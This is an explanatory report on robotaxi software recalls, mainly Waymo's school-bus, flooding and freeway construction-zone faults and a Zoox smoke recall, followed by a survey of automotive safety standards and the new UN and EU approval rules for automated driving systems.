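US law requires a manufacturer that finds a safety defect in its vehicles to report it to NHTSA and fix it free of charge. The law covers defects in how a vehicle performs, so it applies to faulty software as well as faulty parts. Waymo's filings list the automated driving system as the recalled equipment. No car has to visit a workshop for the repair, and because Waymo owns all the cars, it has no customers to notify.

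A software recall can come after the fix. Waymo recalled 1,212 vehicles in May 2025 over software that it had begun to replace with a new release the previous November, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025). The date of a recall therefore doesn't reliably show when the cars had the fault. The recall does create a public record of the defect and the remedy, and the company must then send NHTSA eight quarterly progress reports and three annual ones. If problems continue, NHTSA can open a recall query to investigate whether the remedy was adequate.

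While engineers work on the software, a company can keep its cars away from the situation they handle badly by shrinking their operational design domain. For example, it can close certain roads to the fleet or suspend service in heavy rain. It can impose such a limit within hours because the cars do not need a new driving capability. But it has to know where or when the danger will arise, and it loses business while the limit is in place.

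### Cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on

In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars slowed or stopped for school buses and then drove past them while their stop arms were still out.

Waymo explains the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have a feature that keeps them from obstructing "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. If the software determines that a car is in such a vehicle's way, the car moves, which is sensible when a city bus is trying to pull out. The feature had caused no known trouble of this kind until Waymo changed how another part of the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that change, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car moved off.

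The car had responded to the bus, so the stated defect was in interpretation and planning, and a sharper camera would not have helped. A change to the predictions altered what an old feature did, which shows why developers have to retest features they have not touched.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases the software with the new prediction method |
| Mid-September | The release reaches the fleet broadly |
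| 22 September | In the first known event, a car slows to 5 mph for a bus, then proceeds |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides to send out an urgent fix |
| 5–17 November | Waymo updates the cars in stages |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, which covers 3,067 vehicles |
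| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a recall query into 2,895 vehicles |

Waymo's own monitoring found the first event, for which police issued no citation. NHTSA learned of the problem from a media report about a car in Atlanta that had also passed a bus on 22 September. The car came out of a side street, stopped, then drove around the front of the bus near children who were getting off. NHTSA thought it very likely that similar incidents had happened earlier, given how many miles the fleet had driven.

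The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations by late November. In one, a car drove past "while the student was still in the road," according to the district's letter (quoted in Michigan Public, 2025). Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, and reported no collisions.

In the new software, staying stopped for a school bus with flashing lights or an extended stop arm now takes priority over getting out of another vehicle's way. This is a better fix than improving the predictions alone, because the car should stay where it is even when a prediction is wrong. It still depends on the car detecting the flashing lights or extended arm.

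Austin's school district also wanted an operating limit, and asked Waymo to stop driving while children travel to and from school. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA's defects office, Topka (2025) asked the company whether it would do so, whether it had a fix and whether it planned a recall. Waymo's recall report doesn't mention such a limit. A Waymo car was still driving in Austin at 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, when it passed a loading school bus after the remote worker's wrong answer.

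Five of the Austin violations came after Waymo reassured the district in a letter of 5 November, according to the trade magazine School Bus Fleet. They are weak evidence against the fix, because the update did not reach the last cars until 17 November. Companies update in stages so that a mistake in the new software affects only a few cars at first, but the other cars keep the old fault for longer. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed the updated cars handled encounters with school buses better than human drivers.

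### The recall query of November 2026

NHTSA's later finding is harder to explain away, because most of the incidents it identified in its first investigation happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo had finished updating the cars. The regulator has closed that investigation and replaced it with the recall query. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), NHTSA will use the query to assess the remedy and look for the causes of the later incidents.

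Waymo replies that it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026, according to St-Pierre (2026), *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*. This can be true even if NHTSA is right about the dates, since the later incidents may have happened mostly between November and March, or may not have led to citations.

NHTSA's opening of a query does not mean it found that the remedy failed, and the fix may have greatly reduced the weekly number of incidents even though most of those NHTSA counted came after it. The faulty release was in broad use for about nine weeks, whereas about 35 school weeks passed between the end of the update and the opening of the query. For example, the fix might have cut weekly incidents by 70%. If nearly all the earlier incidents fell within the nine weeks and NHTSA's count runs up to the query, the 35 weeks would then produce as many incidents as 10.5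 weeks at the old rate, and 54% of the total would come after the fix. NHTSA has not published the total, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out, so outsiders cannot calculate the actual change.

Even a 70% reduction would leave much to explain, and some of the later incidents may have a different cause. The car on 12 January, for example, moved off because of the remote worker's answer, and no change in the ranking of duties would have prevented that. A fix can remove the cause engineers identified while the behaviour that worries the public continues for other reasons.

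### Standing water

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. Four days later, Waymo decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. The defect, as Waymo describes it in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), is that a car on a faster road may slow down but not stop when it detects that a lane may be impassable.

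Again the sensors had largely worked. Slowing down is a reasonable first response to a doubtful alarm, as the earlier calculation of false alarms showed, but it helps only if the car uses the extra time to check whether the alarm is right. If the car still cannot tell how deep the water is when it gets close, it has to stop.

The interim limit took effect on the day of the incident. Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. This protects the fleet only as well as Waymo can predict where water will collect. Flooding from a burst water main on a dry day, for example, would presumably not trigger the weather-related controls. Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed its report in May 2026, and NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) required the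 company to file an amended report describing it.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's recall over freeway construction zones followed 13 events, which the company describes in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In Phoenix, one car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April failed to recognise signs closing a ramp and drove past them into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars receive information about closures and respond to them. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane, the kind of repeated mistake that shared software tends to produce.

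Waymo attributes the May events to cars failing to recognise the construction zone, giving too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The second explanation resembles the school-bus fault because in both, a rule that is usually right, such as moving away from a hazard, overrides one that matters more.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May. Its fix improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them a higher priority and made cars slow down when they might be inside one. It also gave remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered a zone. The company started updating the cars on 16 June, began resuming freeway trips on 25 June, and had updated every car capable of driving without a human by 29 June.

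The problem returned about three months later. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November, all without collisions or injuries. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November. It cited repeated entries into construction zones despite the company's corrective actions, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo then stopped using freeways everywhere, which affected five of its 13 operating areas.

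A new recall, announced on 20 November, covers 4,488 vehicles. Waymo had no final fix at the end of that month, so the ban on freeway trips served as the remedy. The ban is crude but dependable, because a car that never enters a freeway does not have to recognise a closed lane there. A second recall announced the same day concerned cars that did not stay stopped for police officers directing traffic by hand, a fault Waymo had already corrected.

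| | School buses | Flooding | Construction zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| First known event | 22 September 2025 | 20 April 2026 | 11 April 2026 |
| Interim limit | None in the recall report | Same day | After the April events, and again from 19 May |
| Decision to recall | 2 December 2025 | 24 April 2026 | 8 June 2026 |
| Software fix on all cars | 17 November 2025 | In development in May 2026 | 29 June 2026 |
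| Afterwards | NHTSA is examining later incidents | | 11 more incidents and a new recall |

### Smoke

Zoox issued a software recall in July 2026 because smoke may confuse its robotaxis (Campbell, 2026, *Zoox Issues Software Recall Because Its Robotaxis May Be Confused By Smoke*). This problem starts closer to the sensors than Waymo's problems do. Smoke can block a camera's view and reflect a lidar's light as a solid object would. A car that treats all smoke as an obstacle may block a street that a fire engine needs, while one that ignores smoke may drive towards a fire or a person it cannot see.

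Smoke is also harder to avoid with an operating limit. A company can look up planned roadworks and, to some extent, forecast floods, but a building can catch fire on any street at any time. Limits based on maps or weather would help with a large wildfire but do little about a single burning car. The software therefore has to handle more of the problem, perhaps by slowing the car early and requesting remote help before the car reaches the smoke. NHTSA had recently called on companies to improve how automated vehicles respond in emergencies.

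### How quickly and how reliably fleets improve

Waymo's operating limits took effect within a day of the flooding incident and of the May freeway incidents. Its software updates took longer to finish, eight weeks from the first known school-bus event and six weeks from the May freeway events. At two million miles a week, the fleet drove about 16 million miles in those eight weeks, though some cars already had the fix towards the end. Eight weeks is still quick compared with a recall that relies on owners to bring their cars in, and the update reached every affected car.

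However, the updates have a worse record of correcting the cars' behaviour than of reaching every car. Closed-lane incidents resumed after the construction-zone remedy, and NHTSA has enough evidence of incidents after the school-bus remedy to question that one too. These cases are too few, and all from one company, to estimate how often such fixes fail, but they suggest that a company should keep an operating limit in place after an update until its cars have met the difficult situation many times without trouble. Waymo began to resume freeway driving nine days after the first cars received the June software.

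The counts also depend heavily on how closely each district monitors its buses. The bus in the January incident carried cameras that record vehicles passing its stop arm. If the cars drove identically in two districts, one with cameras on all its buses might record 20 violations, while one with cameras on a tenth of them would record two. Education Week (2026) reports that Austin and Atlanta passed violations to the police, that Los Angeles had none on record, and that other districts did not reply. Some of the videos also show human drivers passing the same buses. After the first news reports, districts may have searched their footage more carefully for Waymo cars, which would raise later counts. A period without citations can mean that the cars improved, that nobody checked, or that schools were closed for the summer.

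The useful measure of the fix is the share of stopped school buses that the cars passed illegally, before and after it. A low crash rate would not show whether the fix worked, because Waymo reported no collisions in the school-bus cases or the autumn closed-lane incidents. Waymo is best placed to calculate the share, since its engineers found the fault while analysing a rise in the rate of such events. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus and requested details of every known incident. The regulator can fine a company up to $27,874 a day for each failure to answer. If Waymo published the before and after rates, people outside the company and the regulator could judge the repair.

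## What the engineering standards ask for

Waymo found its school-bus fault only after its cars had begun to pass buses on public roads. Engineering standards describe work that companies can do earlier to find and reduce such hazards. The standards are voluntary unless a law or a customer's contract requires them. Five documents matter most for automated driving, and all of them apply to a missed stop sign.

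| Document | Current edition | Subject | Example for the stop sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Second, December 2018 | Malfunctions | A software fault deletes the sign from the car's list of objects |
| ISO 21448 | First, June 2022 | Hazards without a malfunction | Snow hides the sign from a working camera |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | First, December 2024 | AI components and their data | The detector trained on too few snow-covered signs |
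| UL 4600 | Third, March 2023 | Safety cases for vehicles that no human supervises | The company argues that the remaining risk is acceptable |
| ISO/TS 5083 | First, April 2025 | Level 3 and 4 driving as a whole | The company states what it expects of the city that maintains the sign |

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes four of the five standards and plans to revise all four. UL Standards & Engagement, an American standards body, publishes the fifth, UL 4600.

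### Rating a malfunction

Under ISO 26262, engineers first list the ways a function could go wrong. *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (2026), a study of driverless vehicles in a depot, uses four prompts: the function is lost, does too much, does too little or works intermittently. For example, a car that should stop at stop signs might fail to brake, brake too hard, stop beyond the line or detect the sign in only some frames.

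The engineers then rate each hazardous event on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal), and controllability from C0 (generally controllable) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control). Exposure runs from E0 (almost never) to E4 (very frequent). It measures how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous, not how often the part breaks.

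*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains that the three ratings can be combined by adding them. A sum of 10 gives an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) of D, the strictest. Sums of 9, 8 and 7 give C, B and A. A lower sum, or a zero for any of the three ratings, gives QM ("quality management"), which means that the company's ordinary quality procedures are enough. The result depends heavily on the situation, as our own ratings of the stop-sign hazard show.

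| Malfunction makes the vehicle miss a stop sign | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless car at 30 mph | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 | ASIL D |
| Same car, counting only junctions with crossing traffic | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | ASIL C |
| Car with an attentive driver who can easily brake | 3 | 4 | 1 | 8 | ASIL B |
| Driverless depot vehicle below 10 mph, pedestrians present | 1 | 4 | 3 | 8 | ASIL B |
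| Same vehicle, pedestrians kept out | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | QM |

The 2018 paper notes that controllability generally rises to C3 from Level 3 upwards, because the person in the car may be unable to take control. The first two rows describe the same car on the same roads, and their results differ only because the engineers defined the dangerous situation differently.

Such ratings depend on expert judgement. In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 hazard analyses from industrial projects, all about cars that accelerate without a command. Two engineers reviewed each analysis and agreed on about 90% of the entries. They started from an existing analysis, so engineers working independently would probably agree less often. The best result from nine language models matched the experts' ASIL in only 53% of cases. When the models had to write out their reasoning, they labelled 41%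 of the hazards that deserved an ASIL as QM, compared with 15% when they did not.

The ASIL determines how strict the design and testing requirements are. Engineers also write a safety goal, such as "a malfunction must not make the car cross a stop line without stopping", and set a fault tolerant time interval. This is the time from a fault to the hazardous event if no safety mechanism responds.

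Suppose a car travelling at 30 mph loses its front camera 30 m before the line, just as it should begin its normal braking. If nothing responds, the car crosses the line 2.2 seconds later. Even braking at 7 m/s², it needs 13 m to stop, so it has to detect the fault and start braking within 17 m, or about 1.3 seconds.

The next edition is well advanced. ISO opened a 12-week ballot on a draft of Part 8, which covers supporting processes, on 14 October 2026, and voting runs into January 2027. The standard's scope is a larger limit. ISO (2018) states that the standard "does not address the nominal performance" of electronic systems, so a camera and computer built to ASIL D can work exactly as specified and still miss a snow-covered sign.

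### When nothing is broken

ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), defined as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies (ISO, 2022). The insufficiency may be in the specification or in the performance. If a car needs 30 m to stop and the developer asks for a detector that reads stop signs from 25 m, the specification is insufficient. If the developer asks for 60 m but the detector can read them only from 25 m in low sun, the performance is insufficient.

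The standard also covers remote assistance that can affect a vehicle's decisions, so it would apply to the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin. It probably would not cover a stop sign that an attacker has put stickers on, because it excludes cybersecurity threats.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, go through the standard clause by clause. For the stop sign, the work would look roughly like this:

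1. **Specify the system.** The developer describes how the car should behave at stop signs and in which conditions it will drive.
2. **Evaluate the hazard.** The car might fail to brake while another vehicle crosses. The developer decides how much risk of this is acceptable.
3. **Find the causes.** Engineers look for insufficiencies and for triggering conditions, the circumstances that expose them. A branch across the sign is one.
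4. **Change the design if the risk is too high.** The developer might add a map, lower the car's speed or exclude some junctions.
5. **Test.** Engineers test the known dangerous scenarios, then search for unknown ones.
6. **Judge the remaining risk.** If it is acceptable, the company can deploy the cars, but it has to keep looking for new problems.

The aim is to shrink two sets of hazardous scenarios, the known and the unknown. A snow-covered sign is in the known set until the developer adds a map and tests show that the car now stops. To shrink the unknown set, engineers first have to discover what is in it. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes a tool that generates layouts for a simulator and flags any layout for which

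g < 0 at some moment between 0 and T,

where g is a measure of safety and T is the end of the run. For a stop sign, g could be the distance left to the line until the car has stopped, so that a negative value means the car crossed the line first. The tool can discover only dangers that the simulator is able to represent. If the simulator has no snow, the search will never find a snow-covered sign.

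Czarnecki and Kuwajima criticise the standard for offering only high-level guidance on process and no way to describe errors over time, such as the long runs of missed frames that make a tracker fail. They propose working backwards from a dangerous behaviour to the pattern of errors that would cause it, then limiting how often that pattern may occur.

If a car's tracker accepts a sign only after four detections in a row, and the car has to start braking 30 m before the line, any approach without four consecutive detections before that point is dangerous. A limit on such approaches would have exposed the redesigned sign patterns of Wang and colleagues much more clearly than the average detection rate did.

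Averages can also hide how serious the errors are. *When and How Severely* (2026), a study of driving models under sensor noise, points out that two kinds of disturbance can produce the same average error in the planned path but different shares of severe failures. It also argues that a single noise limit for all situations was too strict in four of its six scenarios. A developer who wrote one entry for "sensor noise" would therefore restrict the car more than necessary in those four.

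ISO has registered the second edition of ISO 21448 as a project but has not yet put a draft to the vote.

### The detector and its training data

A developer who finds that snow causes missed detections still has to correct the neural network, and neither of the older standards explains in much detail how to do that. ISO/PAS 8800 fills part of that gap. ISO (2024) describes it as covering wrong outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors of AI elements, mainly those that use machine learning. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", is a document that ISO can issue before experts have agreed on a full standard.

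The specification connects the behaviour of the car to the data behind the model. As Abbaspour and colleagues explain, developers should be able to trace each safety requirement for the AI to the matching requirements for its dataset, and back again. For the snow-covered sign, the chain could be:

| Level | Example requirement |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | Stop at stop signs that are partly covered by snow |
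| AI model | Detect such a sign in four consecutive frames before the car is 30 m from the line |
| Dataset | Include signs with different amounts of snow, photographed from 30 to 80 m, in every city the cars serve |

If the cars later miss snowy signs in one city, engineers can follow the chain down to the dataset and check whether it contained enough pictures from there. They can also follow the chain up to find which behaviour of the car needs a new test after someone removes a batch of badly labelled pictures.

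The specification also requires monitoring after deployment and a new approval for any modified AI system before it goes back into use. The school-bus fault, which followed a change to Waymo's software, shows why these steps are needed.

Developers still lack an agreed way to measure whether a detector is good enough. BSI, the British standards body, lists a proposed ISO report on methods and metrics for evaluating the safety of vehicle AI. A full standard will eventually replace the specification, and ISO registered the part with its general requirements as a project on 7 October 2026.

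### Hazards from parts rated QM

Companies often leave QM components out of their detailed safety analyses. Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm argue that this is a mistake for AI components, and support the argument with one worked case.

The case concerns a Level 2 feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. An AI component checks whether the car is on a suitable road. In the example, the component wrongly places the car on a motorway when it is on a similar road nearby. The car offers hands-off driving, the driver accepts, and the car follows a badly calculated path out of its lane and hits something.

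Abbaspour and colleagues rate the event S2 for severity, E2 for exposure and C2 for controllability. The sum is 6, so under ISO 26262 the component is classed as QM (quality management) and the hazard needs no special safety measures. But ISO 21448 requires an assessment of the remaining risk whenever severity and controllability are both above zero, as they are here.

They use this analysis to derive requirements for the component. It must combine satellite positioning, camera and radar. It must keep its accuracy within two percentage points across urban, suburban and rural areas and make at most one false classification in ten hours. It must also check its sensor calibration every ten minutes and update its map daily.

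The numbers are illustrative, and Abbaspour and colleagues assume, without showing, that the original risk was too high. At 100 km/h, one false classification in ten hours is one per 1,000 km, whereas the paper's example of an overall target is one undesired event per million kilometres. The component would meet that target only if no more than one false classification in a thousand led to such an event, and the company would have to demonstrate that separately.

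The conclusion is sound for driver assistance, where having a driver lowers the controllability rating. It matters less for serious hazards in driverless cars. With controllability at C3 and severity at S3, even the lowest non-zero exposure gives a sum of 7, so a missed stop sign that could kill someone is never rated QM. The SOTIF analysis is still needed, however, because an ASIL at any level covers only malfunctions.

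### Putting the argument together

By this stage, a company has hazard ratings, test results and dataset records, but nothing that explains why they show the car is safe. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) argues that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are insufficient for Levels 3 to 5 and that the newer UL 4600 and ISO 5083 complement them.

UL 4600 calls for a safety case made up of claims, arguments and evidence. The company has to keep it up to date with experience from the road. The third edition added autonomous trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). The standard assumes that no human supervises the driving, so a company cannot cite an attentive driver as the safeguard if its system might misread stop signs. Its scope includes services and infrastructure that affect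 safety, so a safety case that relies on maps or remote staff has to cover them too.

The standard provides lists of topics to help companies avoid omissions. ULSE's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022) describes these lists as non-exhaustive and the requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case.

ISO/TS 5083 covers Level 3 and 4 systems from design to use on the road. The contents listed in its preview (ISO, 2025) include criteria for acceptable risk, validation by calculating collision rates, field monitoring and instructions for first responders. It also separates what the automated driving system must do from what it needs others to do. For example, the car must read a stop sign, but its developer may assume that the city trims the branches in front of the sign. Once the developer writes down that assumption, someone can check whether it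 holds.

The document exempts any system that was in operation or under development before its publication in April 2025. Most robotaxis now on the road are therefore exempt, although their makers can still choose to follow it.

### A fragment for the stop sign

A complete safety case for a driverless car would contain a great many claims. The fragment below covers one of them, with invented figures.

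| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Within its operational design domain, the car runs a stop sign in fewer than one in 100,000 approaches |
| Argument | The map records the signs, so the car stops even if its camera misses one |
| Evidence from simulation | The car stopped in all 300,000 simulated approaches in which the camera could not see the sign |
| Evidence from a test track | Staff put a bag over the sign, and the car stopped at the line in all 200 attempts |
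| Evidence from the road | Reviewers check a random sample of recorded junction crossings every week |
| Doubt | The city may have put up a sign that the map does not yet record, and a branch may hide it from the camera |

*A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) uses the term "defeater" for anything that weakens or invalidates a safety claim. It cites earlier work suggesting that a systematic search for defeaters can counteract confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that one is right.

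The simulation and the track test do not answer the doubt here, because in both of them the map contained the sign. Suppose that one in 1,000 stop signs on the fleet's routes is newer than the map, and that the camera misses 10% of signs. The car then has neither source of information in

0.001 × 0.10 = 0.0001

of its approaches, or one in 10,000. If it drives on each time, it runs stop signs ten times as often as the claim allows. The real figure could be higher still if, as in the earlier map example, the car also doubts new signs that its camera detects.

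If a new sign takes 30 days on average to reach the company's map, cutting the delay to less than three days would bring this part of the risk below the limit. Cities could notify the company of new signs, or a car that detects one could warn the others. The company could also keep its cars away from junctions with recent roadworks. If none of this is practical, it has to weaken the claim and then decide whether the higher rate is acceptable.

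The weekly review checks whether the fragment's claim still holds over time. If vehicles ran three stop signs in a sample of 10,000 approaches, that would be strong evidence against the claim, however good the simulation results looked.

### Paperwork or performance

Critics object that standards of this kind certify paperwork, so a company can hold the workshops, fill in the tables and write the argument, and its cars may still drive badly. None of the five documents sets a minimum share of stop signs that a car must obey. The numerical targets in ISO 26262 are for random hardware failures. ISO 21448 leaves developers to justify their own limits. Abbaspour and colleagues list several principles developers can use, such as being at least as good as existing systems or reducing risk as far as is reasonably practicable, and these can lead to very different numbers. One company might accept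 its cars running a stop sign once in 100,000 approaches and another once in ten million, and both could follow the standard.

Industry guidance can be looser still. *Code of Practice for the Development of Automated Driving Functions* (Cao, Griffon and colleagues, 2021) gives developers 155 main questions, such as whether they have planned an appropriate fallback. The questions do not necessarily have a right answer, and "no" may be acceptable. The code is mainly meant to get developers to think about each topic and record their reasons.

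Defenders of safety cases reply that no fixed test could cover open roads. Underwriters Laboratories quotes Koopman, who led the development of UL 4600, as saying of its first edition that a safety case gives the flexibility to help ensure safety "without overly constraining the use of this quickly evolving technology". If a regulator required 500 correct stops on a test track, for example, developers would soon tune their cars to that track, and the result would be little evidence of how the cars handle branches, new signs or a sign meant for another road.

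The defenders are right that a fixed test cannot prove a car safe, but it can show that a car is unsafe. If a car fails to stop at a clean stop sign on a dry track, no document should outweigh that result. Performance tests work well for narrow functions, and ISO 23793-1 already includes them for the simpler kinds of safe stop. The case for flexibility is strongest for rare and unforeseen situations that such tests leave out.

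For those situations, a safety case can contain a performance bar if the company commits to a number, as in the fragment above. Waymo, for example, could set a limit on the share of stopped school buses that its cars pass illegally. But the company chooses the number, gathers the evidence and usually keeps both private. A voluntary standard cannot force it to disclose them, so outside scrutiny depends on what the law requires.

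## What the law requires before deployment

Countries differ in when they require a company to show its evidence to outsiders. The EU and the UK use type approval, in which a public authority must approve a vehicle model before the maker can sell it. The United States uses self-certification, in which the maker declares that its vehicles meet the federal standards and the regulator steps in later if it finds a problem. In June 2026 the United Nations adopted rules meant to work with both systems.

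### Two UN texts and their legal status

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body that sets international vehicle standards, adopted two texts on automated driving systems on 24 June 2026. They share a technical foundation but belong to different treaties, as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement that includes the EU, Japan and South Korea. It binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, China and Canada. It has no force until a country writes it into its own law. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each member should start that process, and a member that decides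 it cannot use the text must explain why in writing.

Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the members of the draft on 30 July 2026. The draft counts as adopted after six months, at the end of January 2027, unless more than one-fifth of the members have objected by then. It then enters into force the same day, except in countries that have objected or have given notice that they will not apply it from that date. This is later than UN News expected in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, which said the regulation would take effect about a month after the June vote.

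### What a maker has to show

The two texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, the Japanese co-chair of the group that drafted them told the World Forum (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). The table lists the main duties, with our own examples.

| Duty | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety management system | Audited processes for finding and reducing risks over the system's whole life | A named team retests behaviour at school buses after every software change |
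| Safety case | Claims, arguments and evidence that no unreasonable risk remains | The maker argues that the car stops even if its camera misses the sign |
| Testing | Simulation, track tests and public roads, with proof that each method is credible | The maker states that its simulator cannot represent snow |
| Driving performance | Safe driving in normal, critical and failure situations | The car gives way after stopping, and brakes if a cyclist rides out |
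| Fallback | Reaching a mitigated risk condition when the system cannot go on | The car pulls over after losing its front camera |
| Data recording | Storing safety-relevant data on the vehicle | Investigators can see what the car did at the junction |
| Monitoring and reporting | Watching the fleet and telling the authority about serious events | The maker reports a crash at a stop sign |

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) calls the safety case the "center of gravity" of the GTR. An approval authority reviews the safety case under Regulation 185, while each country decides who reviews it under the GTR.

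The standard is a competent and careful human driver, and makers have a lot of freedom in how they apply it. Under a draft of the official guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, makers are asked to explain how they define such a driver, and no approach is presumed better than another. The definition they choose can decide the result. By Waymo's estimate, its taxi in Santa Monica did better than an attentive driver starting at 17 mph would have, but it probably did worse than one who had slowed to 15 mph.

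GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists several late changes by delegates that bear on failures. The GTR now requires the maker to state the scope and limits of each simulation tool and to describe how the system responds to failures, whether by falling back, using redundant or different systems, or removing some automated functions. For example, a car that has lost a radar might stop offering motorway trips. The detailed rules on confirmatory track tests apply only if somebody conducts or requires such a test, so a maker may never face one.

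Another change requires the recorded data to include images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. If the Cruise taxi in San Francisco had carried such a recorder and the impact had triggered it, the images would have covered the first stop and most of the time the car spent dragging the woman, since it came to rest 8.8 seconds after hitting her.

The rules distinguish features that need a person ready to take over from those that do not. If that person fails to respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a mitigated risk condition, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the software vendor Autocrypt. Four countries and a road-safety group evidently found the text less clear than this summary, because in October 2026 they proposed stating explicitly that the car must fall back to such a condition if the person is still not properly engaged when the handover time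 runs out.

### What has to be reported afterwards

Makers must report what Connected Automated Driving calls "critical and significant occurrences" to the authorities. One such occurrence is a failure to reach a mitigated risk condition when the car needed one. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a comment on the draft reporting annex from April, points out that the text does not require a report if the car reaches the condition but stops in an unsafe place, or if it gets into conflicts with other traffic on the way. The regulation does not define an unsafe place.

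Suppose a car loses a sensor, brakes and stops on a railway crossing, and the passengers get out before a train arrives. Because the car is stationary, the maker could record the manoeuvre as a success and report nothing under this heading. The event might still be reportable under another heading, but that would depend on the maker's judgement. The gap matters because dangerous stops that harm nobody can alert a regulator to a problem before anyone is hurt. It was probably still open in autumn 2026, since a British paper from that September lists the definition of the condition, the assessment of its risk and the resulting duties as unresolved.

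A maker must also use judgement to decide whether poor driving amounts to an unreasonable risk. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposes that a performance problem should count only if an analysis of its frequency and severity shows such a risk. That would spare the authorities many trivial reports. But the first Waymo car to drive past a school bus hurt nobody, and a maker analysing that one event might well have found nothing to report.

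The European Commission wants makers to track warning signs as well as crashes. In an October 2026 paper, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, it tested two indicators on recorded driving that contained 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832. Such indicators would show when a fleet follows too closely. Because they depend on another vehicle being near, the maker would also need a separate count of traffic violations to detect a fleet that runs stop signs at empty junctions.

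### The EU regulation

In the EU, Regulation 2022/1426 has set approval rules since 2022 for fully automated vehicles that serve a predefined area or a fixed route, and for automated valet parking. The version in force since March 2026 adds detailed requirements for parking and leaves the general performance requirements unchanged.

The EU's small-series scheme still limits registrations to 1,500 vehicles of one type each year. Waymo's recall of November 2026 covered 4,488 vehicles, about three times that number. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1188* (2026) removed this limit for valet parking, where cars may drive at no more than 30 km/h. But it requires a parking car to avoid every collision with anyone who cuts in, crosses or stands in its path. Because no car can stop instantly, the maker has to choose a speed low enough for the tightest corner of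 the car park.

The European Commission requires an automated driving system to diagnose its own faults and assess whether it can still perform the whole driving task. If it cannot, the system must carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre. As described earlier, it must aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s², and the vehicle may restart only after checks.

Self-diagnosis does not help with a snow-covered stop sign, because the camera still works. The system must also recognise the limits of its operational design domain, and the regulation lists conditions it must detect, including rain, snow, fog, light and lane markings. But a sign can stay covered for days after the snow stops falling. The general duties to detect traffic signs and obey traffic rules still apply, but the regulation does not specify how often the car must succeed.

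An approval authority checks the maker's documents through spot checks and tests, and it may test any performance requirement itself. The maker remains responsible for the system's safety throughout its life, even after approval. The car must record events such as collisions, failures and minimal risk manoeuvres, along with the reason, time, place and software version. The required records don't include images, so if the car had misunderstood the scene, an investigator would have less evidence than under the UN rules.

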